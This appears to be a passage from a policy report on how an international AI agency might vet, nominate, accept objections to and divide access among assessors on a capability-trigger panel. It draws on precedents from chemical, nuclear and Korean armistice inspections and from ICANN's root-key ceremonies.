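Vetting 80 candidates would take 12,800 hours. An investigator works about 1,600 hours a year, enough for ten cases, so eight investigators could vet all 80 candidates in a year. The unit would also need a head, a lawyer, two people for records and computer security, and two interpreters, bringing it to 14 staff, compared with the IAEA's 900 or more safeguards workers. A single case would probably take four to six months, mostly spent waiting for governments and arranging interviews abroad.

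Investigating just the twelve assessors would take 1,920 hours. Even if every record arrived on the first day, that would occupy all eight investigators for six weeks, twice as long as the panel has.

The effect of this extra vetting can be estimated from the earlier example of a heavily targeted pool, in which 160 hostile and 722 honest candidates obtained certificates from both their home state and the rival. If the unit then caught 30 percent of the hostile candidates and wrongly refused 5 percent of the honest ones, the hostile share would fall from about 18 to 14 percent. A panel of twelve chosen at random would have about an 84 percent chance of including at least one hostile member, down from 91 percent. If the unit caught 60 percent, the chance would be about 66 percent. An agency that faced such a pool would have to assume that someone on the panel was disloyal and limit what any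 one assessor could take away.

The calculation leaves out deterrence. A government has less reason to nominate a clumsy agent if investigators are going to call his old classmates.

### Comparing four ways to vet

The agency's own unit should make the decision and treat governments as sources of information. The home state knows most about a candidate's past, the rival state has the strongest motive to look for a hidden employer, and the host state can see whom she meets after she arrives. Each also sometimes has a reason to mislead the agency. In the table, double vetting means a background investigation by the home state and a search of the rival's files. The times for the last three methods are estimates.

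| Method | Most likely to find | Most likely to miss | Who may distrust the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state vetting | Crime, debt, false qualifications | Agents sent by the home state | The rival state | Three to six months for the UK's higher level |
| Host-state vetting | False identities and contacts with foreign officers already known to its service | Agents of the host or its allies | Any state opposed to the host's allies | A few weeks for a file search |
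| Independent vetting | False careers, conflicts of interest, undeclared income | Well-hidden ties to an intelligence service | Either rival, if it doubts the investigators | Four to six months |
| Double vetting | What home-state vetting finds, plus agents already in the rival's files | New agents sent by the home state | Either rival, if the other blocks good candidates | Up to eight months if the searches follow each other |

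## Nominating experts and letting states object

Rival states will each suspect that someone on the panel works for the other, however carefully the agency vets its assessors. A right of objection lets a state act on that suspicion without proving it. The state compares the list of nominees with its own intelligence files and rejects anyone it suspects. It does not have to trust the agency's investigators or reveal what its own have found.

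Like the two-certificate scheme, the right to object does little to catch new agents. Its main value is political, because a government that could have rejected an assessor but did not will find it harder to denounce her verdict. The trigger panel has only 21 days, so the agency would have to settle objections to a roster of experts in advance, so that it could call up twelve of them when a state reported a crossing.

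### The UN's list of investigators

The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) already keeps a roster of this kind for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. The roster serves the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987. Any member state can ask for an investigation, and the Secretary-General can start one without a decision by the Security Council, according to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute. A permanent member therefore cannot veto an investigation. The OPCW has handled most chemical cases since 1997, but biological weapons have no equivalent agency.

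Governments nominate everyone on the roster of the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism. UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (July 2026) lists 649 qualified experts who can join an investigation team, 139 consultants who advise on planning and reporting, and 102 laboratories. The number of qualified experts had fallen by 11 since December.

*Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (United Nations, 1989) sets out procedures written by six specialists, including a Soviet general and an American arms control official. If possible, the Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours of a report whether to investigate on site, and send a team within another 48 hours. He picks the team himself. He should also arrange beforehand with each government to contact its experts directly, which makes it harder for a ministry to delay a mission by being slow to pass on a letter.

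Consultants help him judge whether the nominees are competent, but the main procedures do not provide for a background investigation. These procedures also bind experts to secrecy only until the final report comes out, and a trigger panel would need secrecy to last much longer.

The mechanism needs less vetting partly because it checks the laboratories' work. Two laboratories analyse the samples, and a third analyses them if the results conflict. The laboratories also receive clean control samples that they cannot tell apart from the suspect ones. The trigger panel could similarly mix transcripts from a weaker model with the genuine ones to test whether each assessor's judgement follows the evidence. This might expose a dishonest verdict, but it would not detect a leak.

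Experts on the roster may still need training before they can join a mission. UNODA has run seven basic training courses since 2022. The latest, in Johannesburg in July 2026, taught 16 experts from 11 countries to plan a mission, take samples, interview witnesses and write up their findings. If the other six courses were the same size, about 112 people have taken one, or roughly a sixth of the present roster, although some experts trained before 2022. Donors pay for the courses, and the January issue of *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) warned that funding had become less predictable.

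Once a year UNODA contacts everyone on the roster to find out who responds and who is available. Governments can ask for the results for their own experts. An AI agency should do the same and publish the overall response rate, because without that figure rivals cannot judge whether the roster is large enough.

### The team that waited for Syria

In March 2013 Syria asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, used his own mechanism for the investigation, with help from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. On 26 March he appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead the mission.

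Sellström expected to start work in Syria within about a week, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Searching for the Smoking Gun* (2014). But other governments had reported attacks elsewhere in the country, and Ban would send the team only if it could also visit some of those places. Syria refused to let unfriendly states influence what the UN investigated on its territory, and the team did not arrive until August. On 21 August, just after the team arrived, a sarin attack struck the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The team had to wait five more days for permission to visit. It found clear evidence of sarin but had no mandate to say who had used it.

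A lack of experts caused neither delay. The procedures are meant to get a team there within days, but this one took almost five months to arrive because the UN and Syria disagreed about where it could go. An AI agreement would have to settle access and scope in advance. Otherwise, a well-prepared roster would get a team together sooner, but the team would still have to wait for access.

In its investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in Syria, the UN excluded the countries whose impartiality was most in doubt. *Swede to lead Syria chemical weapons probe* (The Local, 2013) reports, citing diplomatic sources, that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council's five permanent members they could not take part. Russia was Syria's main ally, while Britain and France had passed on allegations against the Syrian government. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, confirmed that UN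 officials preferred a team without the five, and said that Russia did not fully agree.

The Russian news agency TASS described the team as about ten experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization, whose names were not disclosed and who included no representatives of the five. Another TASS report, *UN seeks to conduct unbiased investigation in chemical attacks in Syria*, lists representatives of all five as members. The second report is probably wrong, because it contradicts both the first and what Churkin said he had been told.

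The permanent members were kept off the team but remained involved. According to a White House statement reproduced in a chronology by CBW Events (2018), the United States had briefed Sellström twice by mid-June and would keep him updated. A government without a seat on the trigger panel could likewise influence it by choosing which intelligence to share.

Barring nationals of both rivals from the trigger panel would remove the six assessors whom A and B have most reason to suspect. But each rival would then be asked to halt a valuable programme on the word of a panel with none of its own nationals. If the rivals were the United States and China, the panel would also lose many of the people who know most about advanced models. The UN could find capable chemists outside the Security Council's five permanent members much more easily than the panel could replace those people.

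The procedures let the host country appoint an observer and receive duplicates of samples, but the rules on selecting the team give it no right to reject individual experts. In practice Syria had a stronger power, because it could keep the whole team out. The UN's reluctance to disclose experts' names can protect them from pressure, but it would be difficult to combine with a right of objection, because a state cannot object to someone it cannot identify.

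### Refusing chemical and nuclear inspectors

States have an explicit right to refuse individual inspectors from permanent inspectorates. The rules are similar in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons.

| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA standard safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes inspectors? | The OPCW's secretariat | The IAEA's Director General |
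| Must the state give a reason for refusing? | No, but it may | No |
| What if the state does not reply? | It has accepted the inspector after 30 days | It should reply within 30 days, and its consent is necessary |
| Can it object later? | Yes, with effect after 30 days | Yes, at any time |
| What if refusals hamper inspections? | The Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council | The Director General refers repeated refusals to the Board of Governors |

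Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state that doesn't object to an inspector within three months is also treated as having accepted them. This is a better rule for a trigger panel than requiring consent, which would let a state block an assessor by not replying.

Under the chemical convention, a state also cannot ask for any member of the inspection team to be replaced once it has learned that an inspection is coming. When one state accuses another and demands a challenge inspection, nationals of either state cannot serve on the team. The ban on late removals would suit an AI panel well, because a new objection on the fifth day could otherwise use up much of the 21 days.

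Neither system limits the number of refusals. The safeguard in both is a complaint to a political body, where the objecting state may have allies.

### Iran removes the enrichment specialists

A few refusals can do a lot of damage to an inspection team. On 16 September 2023, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its acceptance of several inspectors. World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* reports that this and an earlier withdrawal removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in a statement published by the IAEA (2023) that these inspectors had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs.

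Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion of IAEA inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). That explanation contained no accusation against the inspectors themselves, so it would not have satisfied a rule requiring reasons that relate to the individual.

Grossi condemned the withdrawals as "disproportionate and unprecedented" and asked Iran to reconsider. The four governments backed him three days later in their *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023). But the agency had to acknowledge that Iran was allowed to refuse inspectors, Reuters reported in *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board of Governors, which is meant to deal with obstructive refusals, took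 no action against Iran at its November meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

Iran did not readmit the specialists. In November 2024 it offered to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The Board passed a resolution criticising Iran the same month, and by February 2025 Iran had not accepted the four. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors in the country left. The dispute was by then about whether any inspectors could work there.

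Iran may also have had real grievances. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (2026) that some states give the agency intelligence on condition that the agency does not show it to the accused country. The agency cannot verify this intelligence independently. Rauf also noted that attacks on Iran in June 2025 and around the start of March 2026 came within two weeks of IAEA reports. He thinks it is wrong to conclude that the reports were the basis for the attacks, but he understands why observers connect them. A state in that position cannot test its suspicions about the agency, and refusing inspectors is one of the few forms of protest that its agreement allows.

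Iran needed to reject only a few of the agency's inspectors, because those few held the knowledge that mattered. A trigger agreement that limited only the total number of objections would let a state do the same to a roster of experts.

### UNSCOM and its borrowed experts

The history of weapons inspections in Iraq makes refusals look more reasonable. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM immediately needed people who understood these weapons, and few of them worked for the UN, so governments lent it many of its experts and usually kept paying them. This was fast and cheap, but it gave the United States and its allies a large role in inspecting a country they had just fought.

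Iraq repeatedly accused the American inspectors of spying. In November 1997 it expelled them, and UNSCOM pulled out most of the others rather than let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality. The inspectors returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. Iraq's complaint had some basis, but it was also self-serving, because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from UNSCOM for years.

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to listen to Iraqi government communications. The New York Times then quoted American officials saying that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March the Post reported that the United States had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge.

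American officials maintained that their help was meant to find weapons, but Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, claimed that Washington had taken over an operation designed for the inspectors. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let any government use the commission for its own spying. The same recording could have been useful both to inspectors and to a government that wanted Saddam Hussein gone, because the Iraqi security services that hid weapons also protected him.

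UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from as many parts of the world as possible. UNMOVIC paid its own staff, trained outside experts in advance and gave UN contracts to those it called up. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for it.

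These rules directly addressed UNSCOM's weakness, but they were tested only briefly because UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the March 2003 invasion. Signing a UN contract also does not prove that someone has stopped reporting to a former employer, as the Soviet staff at the UN showed.

The Iraqi case is a reason not to let governments lend assessors to the trigger panel, however urgent the dispute. It also shows that agreed rules on objections can help the inspecting body as well as the host. Iraq had no such rules to invoke, so its complaint about a few Americans ended with most of the inspectors leaving.

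### Two hundred names for twelve seats

How many objections a roster can withstand depends on its size, its members' skills and how many of them are available. In a hypothetical example, governments and scientific bodies propose 200 experts. Of these, 50 have the skills for a biological trigger dispute, and 25 of those 50 would be available at short notice.

If states A and B each reject 40 percent of 200 names independently, 36 percent, or 72, remain. About 18 of those people have the right skills and nine of the 18 are free, so the agency cannot fill twelve seats. If each of the 18 had an even chance of being free, at least twelve would be available only about 12 percent of the time.

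However, rivals' objections are unlikely to be independent, because A and B would each reject people who seemed close to the other. If they rejected entirely different people, only 40 names and about five usable experts would remain.

The agreement could instead let each rival strike 30 names without giving a reason, which would leave at least 140. If the strikes fell evenly across the roster, 35 of the remaining experts would have the right skills, and about 17 of those would be available. But a rival that wanted the panel to fail would strike the specialists, as Iran in effect did with its withdrawals.

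| Objections | Names left | With the right skills | Free to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival rejects 40%, independently | 72 | 18 | 9 |
| Each rival rejects 40%, with no overlap | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 strikes each, spread evenly, with no overlap | 140 | 35 | About 17 |
| 30 strikes each, with B aiming only at specialists and A at none | 140 | 20 | 10 |

If both rivals used their 60 strikes on specialists, they could remove all 50. A limit on the total number of strikes is therefore not enough, and the agreement should also limit strikes within each speciality and group of countries.

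Suppose the 50 specialists consist of ten from A, ten from B and 30 from third states, and each rival may strike up to a fifth of any group. B can remove two of A's specialists, A can remove two of B's, and together they can remove twelve from third states. That leaves 34 specialists, of whom about 17 would be free. On average, those 17 would include four from each rival and nine from third states. The panel needs three from each rival and six from third states.

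Averages can mislead when groups are this small. If each specialist had a 50 percent chance of being available, there would be about a 30 percent chance that at least one group could not fill its seats. Raising each specialist's chance to 80 percent would cut that risk to less than 1 percent. The agency might therefore gain more from paying specialists a retainer and arranging for their employers to release them than from bargaining over a few strikes.

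States should object before the agency's vetting unit investigates anyone. By the earlier estimate, each case takes 160 hours, and the agency would waste that time on any expert a rival later rejected. If the unit vetted 60 experts first and each rival then rejected 40 percent of them, about 22 would remain, and about 11 of those would be available. The panel would be one member short even if all 60 had the right skills.

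Circulating names early would also make it easier for rivals to target the people on the list. A larger roster reduces this danger. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one of 17 available experts has a good chance of getting its agent onto a panel of twelve, but the chance is much smaller if 100 experts are available. The agency should also choose the twelve by lot within each speciality and group of countries, so that nobody can know in advance who will serve.

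### How freely states should object

Governments will probably ask for an unlimited right to object to experts, since they already have one with the IAEA and the OPCW. This right protects intelligence sources, because a state never has to explain its objection, and it may persuade a reluctant government to sign. A permanent inspectorate can usually send someone else when a state objects, but the trigger panel may have no substitute for the two or three people who understand a particular pathogen.

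The opposite approach is to require the objecting state to give a reason and let someone judge it. New START does part of this by listing narrow grounds for refusal. An AI agreement could list proven dishonesty, undeclared payment by a government or developer, and a serious crime. But a state whose informant has identified an assessor as a spy could not present that evidence without endangering the informant. It would have to withhold the evidence and then reject the verdict, or invent a reason that is safer to disclose.

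Letting each state strike a fixed number of nominees without explanation avoids that choice. American lawyers can similarly remove some jurors without giving a reason. The limit makes a state decide whom it fears most, and each strike it uses in protest leaves one fewer for suspected spies. It could also strike excellent scientists merely because it expects to disagree with them, so the caps within specialities would still be necessary.

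The best arrangement probably combines unexplained rejections with objections that require evidence. While the agency prepares the roster, each state can reject a limited number of candidates without giving reasons, and silence for 30 days counts as acceptance. Afterwards, a state can object only on listed grounds and with evidence that a small committee from third states can examine. Once the panel has started work, an objection does not by itself suspend an assessor, but the committee can remove one within two days if there is clear proof of spying or bribery.

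When a state strikes out a candidate, the agency should choose a replacement from the same speciality and, as with candidates whom the host turns away, from the same group of countries. The allowance of strikes would have to cover several years, because a new allowance for each replacement would let states object without limit.

Objections should also stay confidential. If it became known that the United States had struck a scientist from the list, she might lose a job or a visa over a mistaken entry in a file. The vetting unit should not treat an unexplained strike as evidence against her, since the state may have made it because it dislikes her published views. Confidentiality would prevent other members from seeing that a state was misusing the system, so the agency could publish the number of strikes each state has used in each speciality, without giving names.

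### Finding people who know AI

A roster for AI disputes would be harder to fill than one for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on advanced AI. They give no source for these ranges, and the $3 million figure may apply to only a few people at the richest companies. But even $500,000 is almost four times the top inspector's salary.

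The pay gap is a much bigger problem for permanent staff than for a roster. At 250 working days a year, an engineer on $500,000 earns $2,000 a day. Matching that for the panel's 15 working days would cost $30,000 per assessor, or $360,000 for all twelve. If each earned $3 million a year, the total would be about $2.2 million. Governments could easily afford either sum to settle a dispute over a halt in training. Preparation, retainers and compensation for lost work would add to the cost, but the agency would not have to match company salaries all year. Many of the assessors would also be university biologists, who earn less than AI engineers, so matching their pay would cost less.

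Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW already loses experienced people because of its seven-year limit on employment. Such limits let people of more nationalities serve and prevent officials from staying for their whole careers. An AI agency could apply them to managers and exempt scarce specialists, as long as it vetted the specialists again periodically.

Experts' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. The same team estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months. A specialist who left an AI company three years ago may have few conflicts of interest but not recognise the latest elicitation methods. UNODA offers a refresher course to experts who took basic training more than five years ago. Experts on an AI roster would need one every year.

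People with current knowledge of advanced models often have it because of their ties to a developer. They may work for one, hold its shares, depend on its research grants or have recently evaluated its models under contract. Embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI worsens this problem, because it gives independent experts better knowledge of the models but makes some of them harder to use in a dispute about those companies.

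If a third of the 17 free specialists in the example had worked for A's company in the past two years, only 11 would be clearly independent of it. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be worse, since the remaining candidates would know the subject mainly from publications. The agency should bar anyone with a current financial interest in the model or its competitors, and require a gap of perhaps two years after direct work for the company concerned. If that left too few people, someone with a declared conflict could explain the methods to the panel without voting.

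### The UN and EU panels as sources of names

Two existing panels could supply some candidates. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

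These rules suit a body that writes reports, but the limit of two members per nationality means the panel could not supply the three assessors that each rival needs. The panel does not cover military uses of AI, and its members come from many fields besides dangerous capabilities. If the earlier proportions held, a quarter of the 40 members would have the right skills and half of those would be available, leaving five people. The United States also voted against appointing the first members in February 2026, so it might not accept them as neutral.

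The EU's scientific panel is closer to the task. Under the AI Act, it advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms, based on their expertise and independence from AI providers. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or European Free Trade Association states, such as Norway and Switzerland. The same proportions would yield seven or eight usable people, nearly all European. They could help fill the third-state seats, but China might regard them as American allies.

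Together the two panels would provide about a dozen people before either rival objected to anyone. Their selection rules cover expertise and independence from companies, but not the kind of background investigation that access to a pathogen transcript would require. Members' names are also public, so a foreign intelligence service can study them as easily as the agency can.

The UN and EU panels would be more useful for judging candidates than for supplying them. Consultants already assess the competence of experts nominated to the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Panel members could define the specialities an AI roster needs, set practical tests for applicants and point out gaps without seeing hazardous evidence. The agency could then accept nominations from universities and scientific academies as well as governments, and let individuals apply directly. The UN relies on governments alone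 for its roster.

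## Dividing access among assessors of different nationalities

The agency must decide which of its twelve assessors may open each record and how many must agree on a verdict. By the earlier estimates, a panel drawn from a heavily targeted pool would probably include at least one disloyal member even after vetting. Dividing access can reduce the harm such a person could do alone. Banks and nuclear weapons laboratories have divided access for decades, but mostly to protect things that nobody needs to read, whereas assessors must read the records to judge them.

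### Two people, separate jobs

Under the two-person rule, nobody handles protected material alone. The US Department of Energy applies it to nuclear weapons so that no one has unrestricted access to a weapon while alone (Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *two-person control* also requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A lawyer paired with a biologist could see her photograph a transcript, but he could not tell whether she had misjudged it.

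Separation of duties gives different parts of a job to different people. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces a NIST rule that staff who control access to a system should not also run its audits. On the trigger panel, the official who unlocks a file should therefore not also keep the log of who has read it.

Threshold control requires at least k of n people to act together to open a record or approve a decision. The simplest case is a vault with two keyholders who must open it together.

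These methods all depend on two people being much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone, an assumption stated in the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*. That is usually true, but conspiracies are not rare enough to ignore. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database of crimes at guarded facilities, about 10 percent of which involved more than one insider. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

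Criminals can also force two honest people to cooperate. In December 2004 a gang took hostage relatives of two officials who had keys to the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, describes how the men worked until the bank closed and then let in the robbers, who took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

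Choosing the pair from different countries offers some protection, and makes them less likely to share a loyalty. One gang could reach both families in Northern Ireland, but a government that can threaten a biologist's parents in its own territory may have no way to pressure a colleague from another continent. NIST recommends rotating the people who give joint approval so that they have less chance to conspire, according to the copy of its rule in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*. A panel with few specialists and only 21 days could do little rotation.

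### Splitting a key so that any two of three can open it

A vault that needs two keyholders to open it stays shut if one falls ill. Secret sharing avoids this by dividing a digital key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The agency draws a straight line on a graph that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The line reaches 10 at the first step, 13 at the second and 16 at the third, and each person receives one of these points. If the first and third people compare their points, they can see that the line rose by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so it must have started at 7. One person alone cannot work this out, because lines with many different starting heights pass through any single point.

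To require three people, the agency would use a curve that takes three points to define. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so anyone with too few shares learns nothing about the key.

The agency could encrypt each transcript and use secret sharing to split the key. Those who hold the shares would not have to read the transcript, so a state could help control when it is opened without gaining another reader. But secret sharing protects a transcript only until it is opened, because readers can remember what they have seen.

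### The ceremonies that protect the internet's root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, has publicly used threshold control since 2010. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching numerical address. Digital signatures let the computer check that the answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. Anyone who stole that key could help forge answers for much of the internet.

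The root zone's key-signing key is kept inside a tamper-resistant device in a guarded facility. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to switch the device on. These officers come from separate organisations and cannot be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each officer brings a physical key to a safe deposit box that holds a smart card. The policy publishes a single PIN for all the cards, 11223344, so security depends on the locked boxes and the people present, who must stay while the device is on.

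Another seven outsiders hold shares of a second key that protects the backups, and any five can rebuild it. The backups stay in ICANN's facilities, so restoring them from the shares requires both ICANN and five of the holders. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share. If three lose theirs, the remaining four cannot rebuild the key, and the policy requires a recovery procedure for that case.

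The different thresholds make sense because ICANN needs the root key regularly and the backup key only in an emergency. If each outsider had an 80 percent chance of being able to attend, at least three of the seven would be available 99.5 percent of the time, but at least five would be available only 85 percent of the time.

ICANN also separates the jobs at a ceremony. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter and Lamb, 2010) lists an administrator, controllers for the safes, internal and external witnesses, and the key holders. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the crypto officers also act as witnesses who vouch for the ceremony to the wider internet community. People who were not there can check the scripts, audit logs and photographs, which ICANN publishes along with independent audit reports (IANA's *DNSSEC Information*).

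The best-known problems have been practical. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because it could not open one of its safes. Two months later, the pandemic kept key holders from travelling. For that ceremony, some sent their deposit box keys to ICANN, the organisation they were supposed to check, and watched by video while staff opened the boxes. This kept the internet running, and ICANN produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Its policy's change log records a revision on 7 April 2020 to cover signatures made further in advance.

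An AI panel would also be tempted to relax the rules as its deadline approached. ICANN's policy allows 30 days' notice for a ceremony, longer than the panel's whole assignment, so the panel's key holders would have to be at its headquarters from the first day, with reserves who could replace them.

The root key is easier to protect than a transcript because the device signs with it and nobody has to see it. Outsiders can also use a mathematical test to check whether a signature is false, but there is no such test for a panel's verdict.

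### One disloyal reader, nine false votes, four refusals

A single disloyal reader can leak the evidence. Passing a false verdict takes enough votes to reach a decision, and obstruction takes enough refusals to block a verdict. A rule that makes one of these harder can therefore make another easier.

Suppose each reader has the same probability p of being disloyal, and one reader's disloyalty says nothing about another's. The chance that a given reader is loyal is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are loyal is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disloyal reader is what remains:

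1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an illustrative p of 2 percent, then halves it.

| Readers | Chance that each is disloyal | Chance of at least one disloyal reader |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 21.5% |
| 12 | 1% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 2% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% |

Cutting the number of readers from twelve to four lowers the risk more than halving p through better vetting would. It is also much easier, because the agency can limit readers with a rule, while nobody knows how to halve p. But a small group is still risky if too many candidates in the pool are hostile. In the earlier example of a targeted pool, about 14 percent of candidates were hostile even after three rounds of checks. Four readers from that pool would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one hostile reader.

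Threshold control does not reduce this risk if the people who open a record also read it. If each reader has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, requiring three readers to open a transcript together raises the chance that at least one is disloyal to almost 6 percent.

Adding voters makes it harder for a few disloyal members to control the result, but it also makes a leak more likely if every voter reads the file. If nine of twelve assessors must agree before the panel finds that a model has crossed the trigger, four can block the finding and nine can force it. With p at 2 percent, the chance of four or more disloyal members is about 1 in 14,000, and the chance of nine is negligible.

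These figures make voting look safer than it is. Honest experts often disagree, so a dishonest minority may need to add only one or two votes to reach the threshold.

### Choosing a voting rule

Governments may want the verdict to carry signatures from State A, State B and the third states. This would give each side a veto, and both rivals could have reasons to use it. The veto would be weaker if any one of a state's three nationals could sign on its behalf, because the state would then have to control all three to block the verdict.

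If nine of the twelve members must agree on a finding, A's three members have no formal veto, but they can block it with one ally. Requiring ten would restore the veto, since three refusals would then block a finding.

The rule also has to work when honest assessors make mistakes. Suppose each honest assessor judges the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The last two columns show the results when three members vote as their government tells them and the other nine are honest.

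| Votes needed | Real crossing found, all twelve honest | Real crossing found, three refuse on orders | False crossing found, three vote for it on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98% | 74% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 93% | 44% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 79% | 13% | 0.3% |

Requiring nine votes protects very well against a false alarm, but it lets three obedient members hide most real crossings. Requiring seven makes real crossings harder to hide but false alarms more likely. The exact percentages depend on the 80 percent guess, and real assessors would make some of the same mistakes because they would see the same evidence, but changing the threshold to reduce one risk would still increase the other.

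Eight votes may be the best compromise if states can reverse a mistaken halt within weeks, since the effects of missing a real crossing could be permanent. A state that fears losing its lead to a false alarm will still prefer nine votes.

The agreement must also specify what a failed vote means. If the rule requires nine votes and only eight members think a model has crossed the trigger, announcing that the model is safe would be misleading. The panel could instead require nine votes for either conclusion and report any other result as undecided. Members who wanted to avoid an answer would then have a reason to aim for an undecided result, so the agreement should attach a consequence to it, such as a temporary limit on training while a second panel reviews the file.

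### When a state directs its nationals as a group

The formula assumes that assessors become disloyal independently of one another. But a government that controls its scientists' careers can give all three of its nationals the same order, much as the Soviet mission did with Soviet citizens at the UN.

Suppose each assessor still has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, but A's three assessors are either all loyal or all disloyal, and so are B's. The chance of at least one disloyal member falls from 21.5 to 14.9 percent, because the panel now contains eight independent risks instead of twelve. But the chance of four or more disloyal members rises from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 200. Some of those groups would not act together, because A and B may want different verdicts.

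The two percent figure is also far too low once a government has decided to interfere. If B has instructed all three of its nationals, it will learn whatever any of them reads. Under the nine-vote rule, the three can also block a finding if one other assessor refuses to support it, and that assessor could be an honest sceptic from a third state.

### The neutral nations in Korea

The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or additional weapons. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice treated a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

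*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the commission's early years, when each of its 20 inspection teams had four officers, two from each side's nominees. Ten teams watched designated ports, airports and railway stations, and the other ten were available to investigate reported violations. Neither the commission nor its teams had anyone to break a tie.

The commission first deadlocked within weeks. In August 1953 the northern side asked the commission to investigate three prison camps in South Korea, saying the UN Command had obstructed North Korean Red Cross workers there. The commission could not agree on what its team had found, so it sent no joint report.

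In October the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield in North Korea. It had intelligence that the North had smuggled in fighter aircraft in crates after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first resisted sending a team, which delayed the visit. When the inspectors arrived, they searched the airfield but not its surroundings and found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the flight log, which might have shown when the aircraft had arrived, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign, and again there was no report.

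The host governments caused much of the trouble. In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week at one station, and the contents always matched the North's declarations exactly. From April 1954 the South imposed similar restrictions, and it too stopped showing original documents. Jonsson's sources contradict Time magazine's report that the teams had "freely ranged South Korea".

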